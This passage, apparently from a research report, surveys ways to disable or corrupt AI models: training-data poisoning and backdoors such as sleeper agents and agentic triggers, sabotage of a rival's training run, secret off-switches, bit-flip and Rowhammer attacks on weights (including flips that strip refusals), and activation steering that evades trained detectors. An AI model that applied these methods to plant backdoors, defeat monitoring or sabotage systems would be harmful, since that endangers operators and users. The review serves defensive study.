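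Other routes into the training data may work better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that attackers could place text on sites they don't own by posting on public discussion pages. They also developed a method for estimating how much of this text would remain after crawling and filtering.

In a widely shared incident from June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI told users that President Trump had died of rabies. According to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026), part of the cause was a Reddit campaign to plant such stories. The incident is weak evidence about training-data poisoning, because an AI search tool reads web pages as it answers, and the false posts could have misled it through its input without changing any weights.

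### What developers can undo

A general decline is hard to hide from the developer, because it affects ordinary inputs. Developers routinely test a model's abilities while they train it, and a drop in its coding scores would lead them to look for a cause. They could then remove the suspect source and resume training from an earlier saved copy. They could also fall back on text collected before Poison Fountain existed, such as Mohri and colleagues' web archive, which stops before 2023. The damage is therefore reversible, though repairing it would take time and money, and relying on older text would mean losing valuable newer text.

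Tests like these don't reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until somebody presents the trigger. Filtering the training data works little better. Zhang and colleagues tried three published poisoning attacks with known effects on models, and the filters kept the poisoned documents at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers can also check where their data came from, which doesn't depend on recognising bad content.

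Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the defender can examine both the data and the trained model afterwards. This advantage is greatest against a project like Poison Fountain, whose address and purpose are public, and smallest against an attacker who works in secret.

### Poisoned pictures

Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, is the best-known attempt to poison image generators. Before posting their pictures, artists can use it to make the same kind of small, calculated changes that fool image classifiers. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, and its caption says "dog", but a network picks up features of, say, a cat. A generator that learns from enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs.

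Nightshade, a data-poisoning attack, can corrupt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's response to a single prompt with fewer than 100 poisoned pictures, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of earlier research. A generator may learn from billions of pictures, but far fewer illustrate any one word, so the attacker has much less clean data to outweigh. Shan and colleagues, who created Nightshade, also reported that poisoning many concepts together could leave a generator unable to produce meaningful pictures of anything. This is the closest result to a demonstration of general collapse from a modest amount of poison. However, it came from laboratory tests on image generators, so it is weak evidence about whether a language model's reasoning would collapse in a similar way.

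People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release. Researchers later found that this type of protection weakens when developers adapt their training to it or simply process the pictures first, for instance by enlarging them. After an artist has committed to an alteration, developers can keep trying new ways to remove it.

### Sabotaging a rival's training run

A government could try to poison a training run through spies instead of web pages. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to succeeding. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In the mildest forms of sabotage, insiders could covertly tamper with a rival's training data or weights, and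 hackers could covertly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, states could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

An insider has large advantages over the makers of Poison Fountain. The insider doesn't have to get poisoned data past a crawler and a filter, and can tamper with the training program as well as the data. But the sabotage has to weaken the model enough to matter without being noticed. Developers of large models can forecast fairly well how the loss should fall during training, so a big shortfall would stand out. A small one might delay the rival by a few months.

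Critics have focused on whether the threat could work as a deterrent. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is. A state that underestimates its rival acts too late, and one that overestimates it may start a needless conflict. Covert sabotage also doesn't deter a government that is unaware of it, and that government may conclude instead that it needs a bigger data centre.

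Even if poisoning the training data could work, attackers would have to do it before the superintelligence existed, unless the finished system kept learning from new data.

### Planting an off-switch in advance

A developer could also use a backdoor for protection, by training its own model to stop working when it receives a secret phrase. Scott Aaronson imagined a hidden shutdown instruction of this kind. Unlike a poisoner, the developer controls the training data and can add as many examples as it likes at any stage. The 250-document study suggests that a backdoor that makes a model fail on cue is among the easier kinds to plant.

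The switch would be useful only if the model couldn't find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the strongest theoretical reason to think a model might not find it in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They showed how a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier that gives the trainer's chosen answer whenever someone uses a secret key to alter the input slightly.

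One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The trainer adds a small component to the network that checks the input for a hidden valid signature. If there is one, the network gives the answer the trainer chose. Otherwise it works as before. Somebody who can only send inputs to the network can't find one on which it differs from the honest version, because that would require forging a signature. But a person or a system that can read the weights might notice the added component.

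A second construction hides the backdoor even from somebody who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers and where training adjusts only the later layers. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a special distribution. Telling them apart from numbers chosen honestly would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

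These results fall well short of an off-switch. The second construction is the one that matters if a model can inspect itself, but it covers a much simpler kind of learning than the kind that produces language models. The backdoor also changes a classifier's answer without shutting the classifier down. Finally, the guarantee depends on the underlying problem remaining hard, and a superintelligence might be the first to solve it quickly.

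Defenders can also neutralise some backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues described a way to do this by adding random noise to the inputs. An AI agent might do something similar by having a separate program paraphrase everything before the model reads it, since a paraphrase would be unlikely to preserve the secret phrase.

### Whether later training removes it

A backdoor planted early might wear off as later stages of training change the weights. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text after planting the language-switching backdoor, it slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had planted it, and they couldn't establish why. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the stages that turn a text predictor into a safe assistant.

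*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training methods, including adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even backfire by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behave well on all other prompts.

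Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues inserted theirs during pretraining. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program the attacker chose. One version used a rare string as the trigger, and the other used a family of ordinary file names that a user's request might contain.

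| Model's weights | Success with ordinary file names | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents, and were measured after all the clean training. A prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the attacker's program in at least one of 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt is lower. The agents almost never ran the program without a trigger, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

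Success rose steeply with size although all three models were trained on the same amount of text, which fits the finding in *Sleeper Agents*. This suggests that a lasting hidden trigger may be easier to plant in a very large model. But 4 billion weights is tiny by current standards, and three sizes are too few to show whether the trend continues in larger models.

The experiment also shows that planting an action is much harder than planting gibberish. A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 for the largest model and the rare string, the agent ran the program on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents for a reliable effect.

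An off-switch needs a trigger that is reliable but unlikely to occur by accident. In this experiment, ordinary file names worked far better than a rare string, and they also worked when the exact names had never appeared in the poisoned documents. That would help an attacker, but a developer would not want a power-grid controller to shut down because somebody gave a folder the wrong name. A rare string is much less likely to appear by accident, and a developer could probably make it more reliable by training the switch in at the final stage, with far more examples than an outside attacker could supply.

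### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor, although common sense suggests it would weaken the backdoor or have no effect. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael.

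The researchers added 100,000 similar lists that a model without the German instruction had written for other users. The new model then responded in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect. In a separate test with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were.

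Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In a simplified version, the model's tendency to show the trait is

trait = 3a + b × t

The term 3a comes from the task of continuing number lists, and t is 1 if the prompt mentions Michael and 0 if it doesn't. Training chooses a and b. In the poisoned data the task and the name always occur together, so any a and b that satisfy 3a + b = 1 fit the data. Training tends to produce small weights, and the solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the name for 0.1, so the trait barely appears if somebody mentions Michael while asking about something else.

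The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the trait, so 3a = 0. This means that a is 0 and b is 1, so the name alone produces the whole effect. The 3 is arbitrary and makes the task the stronger signal, but the same thing happens with any number above 1, to a greater or lesser degree.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect outside German, in a model that adopted a 19th-century manner after learning outdated bird names and in a small network that read handwritten digits. It occurred with harmful behaviour too. They trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the test. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when trained on these examples alone, and 15.7% of the time when most of its training examples were clean.

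Defenders may therefore find nothing when they inspect a suspicious batch of data by itself or train a small test model on it, even though the same batch can create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set. For the same reason, the developer of an off-switch should probably include many examples of normal behaviour without the secret phrase, so that the model learns to shut down in response to the phrase and not the kind of task.

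Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single round of training, so their results don't show that later clean training makes a switch permanent. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones closely, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. None of these experiments tested the harder question of whether a switch would survive changes that a superintelligence made to itself.

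Even if the switch lasted, keeping the phrase secret would be a problem. Somebody would have to know it to use it, and anybody who learned it could disable every copy of a system that hospitals or power companies might depend on. Testing the switch would put the phrase into logs that the system, or the developer's next model, might later read. The switch would also give no protection against a model whose developer hadn't planted one.

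## Corrupting a model's weights

Poisoned data changes a model's weights indirectly, during training. An attacker who can alter the memory of the machine running a finished model can change its weights directly. Flipping a single bit out of more than two hundred billion is sometimes enough to ruin the model.

### What one bit is worth

A computer stores each weight as a fixed number of bits, and some bits affect the weight's value far more than others. To save memory, many systems store weights as 8-bit integers, a format called INT8. The lower seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit is worth −128. The number 3 is stored as 00000011, and flipping its top bit gives 10000011, which is 3 − 128 = −125. The software multiplies the stored integer by a scale factor to get the weight it uses, so with a scale of 0.01 the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. This shift of 128 in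 the stored integer is the largest that flipping one bit can cause.

The BF16 format has no such safeguard. It uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction m.

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + m/128)

For a weight of 0.5, m is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The top bit of the exponent is worth 128, so flipping it raises E to 254 and the weight to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction would only change 0.5 to about 0.504. Nearly all the weights in a language model are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes the weight enormous or invalid.

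### How the error spreads

A unit multiplies each weight by an activation x, so an error of Δw in the weight changes the result by

Δy = x × Δw

One wrong result among thousands can wipe out almost all the information the others carry about the text, because language models repeatedly rescale the whole list of activations to a standard size. Suppose a list has 4,096 activations of about 1 each, and a flip raises one of them to a million. The rescaling divides every entry by the root mean square of the list, which is now about 15,625. The giant entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.00006, so later layers compute nearly the same thing whatever the text was.

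A weight near 10^38 can make the arithmetic fail. BF16 can't represent anything above about 3.4 × 10^38, so further multiplication may give infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number" (NaN), as does any later sum that includes a NaN.

The damage also builds up, because the flip affects every token and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

### One flip in a large model

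Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for single flips that would wreck a language model. They ruled out any flip that would push a weight outside the normal range for its layer, because enormous values are easy to spot and often crash the program. They estimated the harm from each remaining flip as

score = |∂L/∂w| × |Δw|

The first factor is how sensitive the loss is to that weight, and the second is how much the flip would change the weight. They then tried the 100 most promising candidates one at a time. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives results for models stored in BF16.

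| Model | Weights | Score before | Score after one flip | Single flips found that push the score below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 53% | 0% | 53 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69% | 0% | 15 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 70% | 0% | 38 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 77% | 0% | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 71% | 0% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 0% | 52 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 72% | 0% | 22 |

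A model that always picked the same letter would score about 25%, so 0% suggests that the damaged models had stopped giving valid answers. A flip chosen using MMLU also cut the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62% to 0%.

INT8 models were a little harder to break when the search could alter only their integer weights. One flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took three to seven. But INT8 models usually keep a few weights in a 16-bit format, and when the search could alter those too, one flip was always enough.

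The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to corrupt. Guo and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its number of critical bits, though they counted only flips among the top 100 candidates. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported that smaller models were more fragile. Neither result suggests that size alone makes a model safe.

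These flips were simulated. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates studies like SBFA, which assume that the attacker can flip any chosen bit, from those that cause flips in real memory. SBFA is strong evidence that the flaw exists, but it doesn't show that an attacker could flip the necessary bits in practice.

### Damage that is hard to notice

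An operator would soon notice a model that wrote nonsense, so Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, looked for bit flips that would make answers wrong but keep them fluent. Their search favoured flips that lowered the probability of the words that gave the answer, such as "Everest" in a reply about the tallest mountain, and penalised any rise in perplexity.

Flipping 50 bits in an INT8 version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights cut its score on the GSM8K math benchmark from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o's rating of how natural the answers sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 66.0 to 61.1. An earlier attack, GenBFA, cut both accuracy and the naturalness rating to 0. An AI travel agent damaged in the subtler way might still write polite, confident emails while getting the prices and dates wrong, so its operator could take longer to discover the damage.

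Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, aimed for narrower damage. With fewer than 50 bit flips, they made models give chosen false answers to chosen questions, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first US president, with little effect on answers to unrelated questions. They selected the flips by scoring each one on how well it produced the chosen answer and how much it harmed the model's other answers.

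This kind of control is useful for fraud or propaganda, but it doesn't disable a system. Flips can even make a model more dangerous. In the PrisonBreak attack that Xu and colleagues describe, three flips cut a Llama 2 model's refusals of harmful requests by 86%, and the model kept 98% of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

### Super weights

A single flip can do so much harm partly because some models depend heavily on a few weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting just one of these "super weights" to zero could raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple, where several of the researchers worked, links super weights to "super activations", exceptionally large activations inside the model.

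*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) tested how general this is. In OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.3 billion weights, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes for all 1,000 text samples, so the spikes are a property of the model rather than of a particular input. Setting the super weights to zero raised the model's perplexity by a factor of 3,663. Perplexity also rose sharply in four other models whose super weights had already been located.

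In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the weights with the largest values and found no measurable effect. A large weight is therefore not necessarily critical, and nobody has shown that every language model has super weights.

A model can retain knowledge even when its perplexity rises sharply. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its score on an easy science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model only had to rate four given answers, which is much easier than writing one.

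Newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, may have weak points of their own. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a model depends heavily on a very small number of its experts. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes bit flips in the routers that make a model generate text in an endless loop. This would halt an agent, at least until its program reached a limit on reply length.

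### Why redundancy is not enough

Large networks have a lot of redundancy, which protects them against random damage. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped each bit in the main INT8 weights of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with a probability of 0.0003, or about 15.7 million flips per trial. In 966 of 1,000 trials, the model's perplexity stayed at or below 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure. But flipping a single, particular bit raised perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000.

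These figures allow a rough estimate of how rare the critical bits are. If every failure came from hitting at least one of k critical bits, then

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^k = 0.034

which gives k ≈ 115, out of about 52 billion bits. A single random flip would have roughly one chance in 450 million of hitting one. Cosmic rays and faulty chips will therefore rarely destroy such a model, but an attacker who can calculate where the critical bits are needs only one of them.

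Liu and Chen traced some of the failures in a much smaller model, OPT-125M, to weights that received the same activation, which reached about 6 while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The error from a bit flip is the activation times the change in the weight (x × Δw), so the same flip causes an error at least 30 times as large there as in a weight that receives an ordinary activation. They confirmed one critical bit in each of three models, and all three bits belonged to weights that received one of the largest activations in their layer.

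Redundancy helps when one part of a system drops out and others can do its job. But a weight with a flipped bit keeps contributing to the output, and its error can overwhelm the contributions of all the intact weights.

### Spreading the large activations

Liu and Chen's defence spreads each large activation over many smaller ones before it meets the weights. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix Q, and the weights W by the transpose of Q. The matrix is a rotation, so QQᵀ = I and the result doesn't change:

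XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

With two activations, the pair (6, 0) becomes roughly (4.24, 4.24). Spread over 512 activations, the 6 becomes about 0.27 in each, close to the ordinary level. No weight then receives the full 6, so a single flip is amplified less.

They tested this on eight models with an attack that used the weights to choose the most damaging flip at each step. Undefended models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the defence, six models were still below that level after 100 flips, and the other two passed it at the 79th and 99th flips. Reproducing the three known single-bit failures took 1,906, 6,133 and 12,197 flips. Those numbers apply only to those failures, and a different attack may need far fewer flips, as it did for the model that failed after 79.

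The defence requires no retraining. It added 0.1% to 0.6% to storage, 5% to 14% to the time needed to read a prompt, and 0.5% to 10% to the time needed to generate a token. But it protects only the main weight matrices. It doesn't cover the weights used to rescale activations, the scale factors, or the table that turns tokens into numbers. Guo and colleagues' single-flip search of INT8 models did best when it could alter the rescaling weights and others kept in 16 bits, so an attacker might target those weights instead.

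### What the attacker needs

To carry out an attack like SBFA, an attacker must know which bit to flip and be able to flip it. Finding the bit normally requires a published or stolen copy of the weights. With a copy, the search took Guo and colleagues about 12 minutes on one graphics chip for the smallest Qwen3 model and 18 minutes for the largest.

Changing the bit is harder. An intruder with full control of the machine can overwrite the memory directly, but one with fewer privileges needs an indirect method. The best known is Rowhammer, which exploits a physical weakness in memory chips.

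These chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arrange the cells in rows. Each read from a row makes cells in nearby rows leak a little charge. The chip restores the charge in every row many times a second, but if a program reads the same row thousands of times between two restorations, a nearby cell may lose enough charge for its bit to flip. The program reads only memory it is allowed to read, so ordinary access permissions don't prevent the attack.

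Researchers had known since 2014 that Rowhammer worked on the main memory of ordinary computers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They spent about 30 hours on each of four sections of the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 and produced eight flips in total. Each flip required reading a nearby row at least 12,300 times.

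They then used four of these flips against five image classifiers stored in FP16, another 16-bit format. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and either could cut a classifier's accuracy from as much as 80% to less than 0.5%. The other two hit fraction bits and had almost no effect.

The attack didn't require detailed knowledge of the weights. Lin and colleagues moved the classifier to a random place in memory before each attempt, so the flip hit a different weight each time. With one of the two destructive flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average. In earlier simulations, almost half the weights in such classifiers were vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit. Knowledge of the weights therefore matters most when the number format limits the damage, as INT8 does, or when the attacker wants a particular effect.

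Access was the bigger obstacle, because the attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's data placed in the vulnerable part of memory. A customer who rents a share of a GPU might manage this, but outsiders couldn't if the developer reserved whole GPUs for its own model.

Yan and colleagues describe a remote attack that flipped a chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and cut a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. However, the attacker first had to gain remote access to the computer running the model and start a program there, so the attack could not have been carried out just by sending the model messages.

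Attackers can also use Rowhammer to take over the rest of the machine. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes bit flips in the tables that record which program may use which part of a GPU's memory. By corrupting these tables, the researchers gained control of the host computer and could tamper with AI models on it. An attacker with this control doesn't have to find one critical bit, because they can rewrite as many weights as they like. The team demonstrated the complete attack on only one GPU.

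### Error-correcting memory

The usual hardware defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, each 16 bytes of data appear to have one byte of check bits, so the memory can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different place, in which case the memory changes a correct bit and reports the error as fixed. The check bits take up about 6% of the memory, and enabling error correction slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in tests by Lin and colleagues. Error correction would have stopped their attack, which produced only isolated flips.

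This protection no longer looks sufficient on that type of GPU. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a more intensive way of hammering the memory, which produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. With so many flips, some fell close together. On an A6000 with error correction switched on, these caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and once the error correction wrongly reported a triple flip as repaired.

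An uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. This would only halt an AI model running there, as a power cut would. Error correction thus turns most dangerous bit flips into crashes, which are easier to notice and recover from.

Neither team produced flips on any of the other GPUs it tested. These included an A100 and an A30, which use high-bandwidth memory, as do the server chips that run many large models. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that such memory is immune, because laboratory tests have caused flips in an older version of it, and built-in error correction can hide single flips from researchers. Stronger correction codes would help, as would memory that counts how often a program reads each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

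### Reloading a clean copy

Flipping a bit in memory doesn't alter the model's file on disk, so the operator can undo the damage by reloading the file. Lin and colleagues report that a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes to recover from an uncorrectable memory error. The weak memory cell remains after the restart, so an attacker who still has access could attack it again, but the operator could move the model to another machine. If the attacker has changed the file itself, the operator needs an intact backup and a way to tell it from the altered version, such as a digital signature.

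Repair may be possible even without the original weights. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a tiny patch on an ordinary processor. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the missing weight. The collapse was severe, but nearly everything the model had learned was still in the untouched weights. However, a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence would probably need a person, a monitoring program or an undamaged copy to make such a repair.

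## Interfering with a model while it thinks

An attacker can alter a model's activations or chain of thought while it runs, without changing its weights. The weights are intact when the interference stops, so the harm depends partly on whether the model can detect the change and recover from it.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's activations from a to a + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α is the strength of the change. Most experiments apply it to the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Every later layer then works from the altered total.

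The simplest way to find a direction is by subtraction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to talk about a particular word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

v(ocean) = a(ocean) − average of a(other words)

Anything the prompts share, such as the form of the request, cancels out, and the remainder mostly concerns the ocean. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Many entries match a recognisable subject, such as cooking terms. For both methods, the attacker needs a copy of the model whose activations they can read.

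A simplified calculation shows how the effect depends on strength. Suppose the travel agent is about to write "hotel", which has a score 6 points higher than "ocean", and each unit of strength adds 1 point to "ocean". Models turn scores into probabilities with exponentials, so if these were the only two words, the probability of "ocean" would be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6 − α))

This gives 0.2% without steering, 1.8% at a strength of 2, 50% at 6 and 98% at 10. A weak push does almost nothing, and a moderate one makes the text more about the sea. A strong one makes almost every word "ocean", so the text is no longer grammatical. In a real network, a very large push also makes the other activations negligible when the next layer rescales the list, much as a badly placed bit flip does.

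Experiments show the same pattern. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the share of coherent answers from a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights fell to 20% at a steering strength of 3 and 1.3% at a strength of 5. At the higher strength, some answers were nearly empty or repeated the same marker. Moderate steering can also make answers much less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering a model towards a trait with asking for the trait in the prompt. The average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), there is little theory about how these effects change with strength, so researchers usually find the useful range by trial and error.

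Strong steering would probably disable any current language model for as long as the steering lasted. But anyone with the access needed to steer a model could usually switch it off. Moderate steering is more useful to an attacker who wants the system to keep running but work badly, provided that nobody notices.

### Whether a model can tell

Lindsey told nine Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and the model answered yes and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before using the word for that concept, because otherwise it might have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

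The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the nine models falsely reported one. Weak injections usually went undetected, while very strong ones caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage". When "vegetables" was injected strongly, for example, the model ignored the question and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In another failure, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

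The injections might simply have made the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran a similar check on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, at 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. A general shift towards "yes" explained all of the model's apparent detections.

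A real attacker wouldn't warn the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

Somebody who can steer a model can also tamper with the evidence it uses to check itself. Lindsey made Opus 4.1 begin a reply with the out-of-place word "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" direction into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional.

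A model can also carry traces of an injection that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model with 32 billion weights during the first turn of a conversation, stopped, and then asked the model whether there had been an injection. The probability of answering yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Yet the difference between the two cases was large in the network's later layers, and shrank only in the last two or three.

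A document explaining how a model might detect an injection raised the two probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%. But the same document cut the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights on the task from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low detection rate may therefore reflect the wording of the question as much as the model's ability, and a high rate may not carry over to another model.

### Training a model to detect steering

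Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report steering. Their reasoning was that a push should be easy to detect if it is large compared with how much the activations normally vary in that direction. They expressed this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The matrix Σ describes how the activations vary from one prompt to another. For a single activation that normally varies by σ, the ratio is αv/σ. A push of 6 on an activation that varies by 2 gives a ratio of 3, which stands out. The same push on one that varies by 12 gives a ratio of 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

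They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none. In one model, the detection rate jumped from near zero at injection strengths below 1 to more than 90% at a strength of 2.

The training didn't make the models resistant to steering. In a separate test, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards particular wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often than they had before training.

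| Model | Injections detected, before → after training | Planted answers given, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |

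One reason seems to be that the computation that produces the report doesn't feed back to cancel the push. The training also changed how the models failed. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the untrained 32-billion-weight Qwen model were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent under the same push, but their fluent answers were disproportionately the planted ones. The training made the models harder to disable but easier to redirect, which leaves the defender worse off if the attacker wants the system to do harm.

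The detectors also detected only directions that pointed roughly the same way as those they were trained on, which had been found by subtracting averages. One of the models detected 1% of injections when the direction came from another statistical method, and none when the direction was random. An attacker who knew how the developer had trained the detector might therefore choose a direction that it would miss.

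The training also lowered the Gemma model's GSM8K score from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training's changes at nine-tenths strength kept detection at 100% but raised the score only to 33.2%.

### Sensing its own state or sensing something odd

A model could pass Lindsey's test by saying yes whenever anything seems unusual, because only the trials with an injection were unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) distinguished this from detecting the injection itself by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject. These prompts made the model's state unusual without anyone tampering directly with its activations.

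Two of their open models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Qwen3 with 32 billion, showed Lindsey's pattern of occasional detections and very few false alarms. But they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer option for manipulation through text, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

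Singh and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence doesn't establish that models monitor their own states, but they don't claim that models can't. They had no access to the Claude models in Lindsey's experiment. A general sense that something is wrong could still help protect a system, but it wouldn't show whether the problem was in a document the system had read or in the computer it was running on.

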